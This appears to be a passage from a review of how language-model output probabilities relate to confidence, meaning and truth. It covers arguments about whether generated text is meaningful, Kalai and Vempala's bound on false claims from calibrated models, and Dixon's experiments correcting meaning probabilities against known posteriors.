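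The completion distribution matches the event distribution only if the training text reports events faithfully and as often as they happen, which it usually does not. For example, Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the colour of a yellow banana.

They therefore object to treating the probability of an answer as confidence in it. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and no other answer is more likely to be right, a model meant to be accurate should give it every time. On this view, we should expect the poor calibration of models after further training.

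This is a serious problem for the account of credence from assent. Suppose the evidence makes *p* 60% likely. A model rewarded for true answers should always say yes, so the formula would give it a credence of 1. A base model might say yes 60% of the time, but according to Hofweber and colleagues it has no beliefs. In practice, preference training usually penalises moving too far from the original model, so the probabilities may end up between 0.6 and 1. They would then reflect both how likely the answer is and how strongly the reward favoured committing to it.

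The objection is weaker for base models. Wagner and Abend distinguish text by someone who saw the outcome from text by someone who had to guess. People who write trivia questions normally know the answers, so the answers are reports rather than guesses. A base model that can't identify the answer minimises its training penalty by giving each candidate a probability equal to how often such a candidate is right. This fits the finding that base models are often calibrated over meanings when they answer directly.

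Wagner and Abend prefer to ask the model to state the probability of an event, because this is the only common method meant to measure the right quantity. They warn that stated probabilities may not add up to one, that a complicated distribution is hard to convey in words, and that models have other biases, such as favouring options in certain positions.

### Does generated text mean anything?

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that generated text has no meaning. If they are right, a meaning function would have nothing to record. They reason that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

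They support the first premise with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose a speaker thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Her listeners will naturally take her to mean the baseball bat, yet most people would judge that she said something false, so what she meant decides what she said. The argument extends to unambiguous words, because the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something about the speaker has to determine which one it is. The intention can be implicit, since it is enough that the speaker's thought about an animal explains why she used the word.

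To support the second premise, Hattangadi and Schoubye point out that tokens often don't correspond to units of meaning, that training rewards the prediction of tokens, and that the same kind of network can process protein sequences without any indication of what its data are about. They also claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. This last claim seems wrong for current models. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that older systems gave each word one fixed list of numbers, but a transformer, the design behind current language models, replaces that list with one that depends on the surrounding words. Hattangadi and Schoubye could answer that the new list needs an interpretation too.

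Some philosophers reject the first premise. Someone who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because the name has a history of use. Perhaps a model trained on that use can refer to him too. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. Grindrod argues that an existing language can give generated text its meaning even if the model has no mental states that are about anything.

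A meaning function does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because it can record what a competent reader would understand. Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that readers understand generated text in this sense, and call the result "ersatz meaning". If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model replies that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, since the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. Because the reader uses the question to interpret the answer, a meaning function takes the question as an input. The meaning probability of *m* is the probability that the model generates a string that a competent reader would take to mean *m*.

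However, the reader must not be too charitable. Hattangadi and Schoubye recommend the interpretation that is likely to teach us the most. If a researcher applied this advice to "03/04" by always choosing whichever date is correct, the answer would never be marked wrong, and measured accuracy would rise without the answers improving. The researcher has to set the rule for ambiguous strings without looking at the reference answer.

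The reply also does not help defend the view that a meaning probability is a degree of belief. If the model intends nothing, its "yes" is only a string that readers take as assent. Hofweber and colleagues assume that models represent the world, but they do not try to prove it.

### Why a calibrated model can state falsehoods

Calibration connects meaning probabilities to truth more directly, but it does not make a model's statements true. Suppose someone asks where a stranger had lunch last Tuesday, and the model can only narrow the answer down to 1,000 equally likely restaurants. If it gives each a probability of 0.001, it is perfectly calibrated, but 99.9% of its answers are false.

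Kalai and Vempala prove that, under certain conditions, a calibrated model must generate some false statements. They consider a model that generates documents without a prompt, and a function that extracts one claim from each document, however the document words it. The model is calibrated if, for every probability *z*, the claims it generates with probability *z* have an average frequency of *z* in real text.

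A group of a million claims could contain one fact, which appears in one real document in a million, and 999,999 falsehoods, which appear in none. The claims' average frequency is one in a trillion. A model that generates each claim with that probability is calibrated on the group, although nearly everything it generates from the group is false.

The model cannot avoid such groups if many facts are missing from its training data. Suppose half of the claims in new documents are facts that the training data never mentioned. A calibrated model can then assign at most about half of its probability to claims in its training data, so at least about half goes to other claims. If the model cannot distinguish which of these other claims are true, and plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, almost all of the probability it assigns to them goes to false ones.

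Nobody can directly observe how many facts are missing, so Kalai and Vempala apply the Good–Turing estimate to the training documents, counting the facts that appear exactly once. Their simplest result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{rate of false claims} \ge G - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *G* is the Good–Turing estimate, *F* the number of facts, *H* the number of plausible falsehoods, and *n* the number of training documents. Miscalibration is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated ones. If *G* is 0.50, miscalibration is 0.05, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact and a million training documents, then at least about 44% of the generated claims are false (0.50 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007).

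The proof assumes that every claim in the training data is true, so errors in the data are not the cause. It also assumes that each document contains at most one claim and that, after training, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true. The last assumption suits arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch, but not arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. The bound also implies little about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala infer that there is no statistical reason for models to invent references to published articles, since most of these appear repeatedly.

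The result also does not mean that false statements are inevitable. A model that only repeated claims from its training data would make none, but in the example its miscalibration would be 0.50 and the bound would fall to zero. Wagner and Abend criticise the result for assuming that calibration is appropriate when a model generates text. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Kalai and Vempala also treat predicting text and generating it as different goals. They conclude that a good predictor may need further training that makes it less calibrated before people use it to generate statements.

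### When every sample repeats the same error

In the lunch example, the low meaning confidence is a warning to the user. But if a model asked for the capital of Australia says Sydney in all ten samples, its estimated meaning confidence is 1, so the user gets no warning.

Calibration allows some errors of this kind. If a calibrated model has a meaning confidence of 0.95 on each of 1,000 questions, its top meaning is wrong on about 50 of them. When we draw ten samples for a question, all ten express the top meaning with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so the model gives the same wrong answer ten times on about 30 questions. Calibration limits how common these errors are but doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

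Drawing more samples does not help, because they all come from the same distribution. Chakrabarti compares a smaller model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model on long texts. When the smaller model begins a false claim, its own uncertainty rises but halves within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model takes three to five tokens to halve. That disagreement cannot be calculated from the smaller model's probabilities alone, because it also depends on the stronger model's. Using a second model can also fail, because two models that both learned from pages calling Sydney the capital will agree.

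### Treating meaning probabilities as measurements

Dixon avoids the question of belief by treating a meaning distribution as a reading from an instrument that needs calibrating. The instrument is meant to measure a posterior, the probability of each state of the world given some evidence. Something other than the language model, such as a statistical model of a disease, has to define that posterior.

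The companion paper, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026), gives an example with three states. For one patient, a reference model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to needing urgent care, 0.30 to needing routine care and 0.10 to insufficient information. The language model's meaning probabilities are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 under two wordings of the prompt, but this agreement does not make 0.55 correct.

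Dixon's method has four steps.

1. Add up the probabilities of the strings that express each state, set aside the residual class, and rescale.
2. Choose one state for comparison, divide the other probabilities by its probability, and take logarithms.
3. On cases with known posteriors, fit a linear relationship, with a constant, between these log-ratios and those of the posterior.
4. For a new case, reverse the relationship to estimate the posterior.

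Suppose there are two states, and the fitted relationship shows that the language model's log-ratios are always twice the correct ones. A meaning probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Halving the logarithm of these odds gives odds of 3 to 1, so the corrected probability is 0.75. Changing a distribution's temperature also multiplies its log-ratios by a constant, but the method is more flexible because it can also shift and combine them.

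The correction can work only if different posteriors produce different readings. Suppose the evidence makes urgent care 52% likely for one patient and 96% likely for another. Urgent care is the most probable state for both, but the two cases may call for different decisions. If both led to the same meaning distribution, no correction could tell them apart. Let *ℓ* and *ℓ*′ be the log-ratios of two posteriors, and let *h* be the function that turns them into the language model's average log-ratios. Dixon requires a positive number *c* such that, for all pairs,

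$$\lVert h(\ell) - h(\ell') \rVert \ge c\,\lVert \ell - \ell' \rVert$$

If the measurement error is at most δ, the error in the recovered log-ratios is at most 2δ/*c*. With δ = 0.05 and *c* = 0.5, this bound is 0.20. As *c* approaches zero, even a tiny measurement error can cause a large error in the posterior.

A large residual class also magnifies errors. Suppose mistakes in sorting and scoring strings add up to 0.03. The rescaled probabilities can then be off by at most 0.075 in total if the states of interest have a total probability of 0.80, and by at most 0.30 if they have a total probability of 0.20.

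### How well did the correction work?

The first experiment in Dixon's main paper compared meaning probabilities with probabilities that the same model stated in its answer. It used 200 short market commentaries based on data from the US Federal Reserve. The possible states were "Risk-on", "Mixed", "Risk-off" and "Unsure". The correct labels came from a manual check against definitions fixed in advance, and they record the right reading of each commentary, not what the market did next. Meaning probabilities gave the right label 88.5% of the time and stated probabilities 81.5%. Meaning probabilities also had a Brier score that was better by 0.144. This is evidence against preferring stated probabilities in general, but one task is not conclusive.

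The second experiment used 520 simulated cases for which the exact posterior over three states was known. It used 240 of them to fit the correction and 100 for the final test. The models were two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini (written "GPT-4.0-mini" in the paper).

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (Jensen–Shannon divergence) | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| Test cases inside the 90% uncertainty region | 94% | 90% |
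| Estimate of *c* from the fitted relationship | 1.89 | 1.85 |
| Share of squared error due to variation between repeated runs | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero if they are identical. With two states, a divergence of 0.04 nats is roughly the difference between giving one state a probability of 0.60 and giving it 0.85. The recovered posteriors are therefore informative on average but not precise. Repeating the measurement would barely help, since nearly all the error remained after averaging over five runs.

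The entropy of the model's answers had a correlation of about zero with the entropy of the true posterior before correction, and 0.74 after it. Each state had only one permitted code as its answer, so the uncorrected entropy was in effect semantic entropy, and it did not indicate how much uncertainty the evidence left. For the same reason, the experiment tested the correction but not the merging of paraphrases.

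The values of *c* in the table describe the fitted line, and individual cases were far from it, typically by more than 7 in log-ratio units. Putting that deviation into the formula 2δ/*c* gives a limit of about 8, so the recovered odds could be wrong by a factor of about 3,000. Dixon also reports that *c* is practically zero when calculated directly from pairs of cases. The evidence for the method is therefore its accuracy on the test cases, and the theorem adds no useful guarantee.

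The last experiments changed the prompts. On 24 cases with two runs each, the estimated posterior stayed within a preset margin after paraphrasing in 94% of runs for GPT-4.1 mini and all runs for GPT-4o mini. Placing the evidence before the definitions of the states, without changing the information, lowered these rates to 71% and 81%.

The estimates did respond to the evidence. Leaving out some of the evidence raised the average divergence from the true posterior by 0.17 and 0.20, several times the error in the main test. In a smaller test of 12 cases, Dixon replaced one piece of evidence with a contradictory one, and the estimate moved in the right direction in 96% and 100% of runs. Adding an irrelevant sentence had little effect.

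The sensitivity to order limits how far a fitted correction can be reused. If a hospital fits a correction on prompts that define the states first and later moves the patient's record to the top, it needs to test the correction again, even though the facts in each prompt are unchanged.
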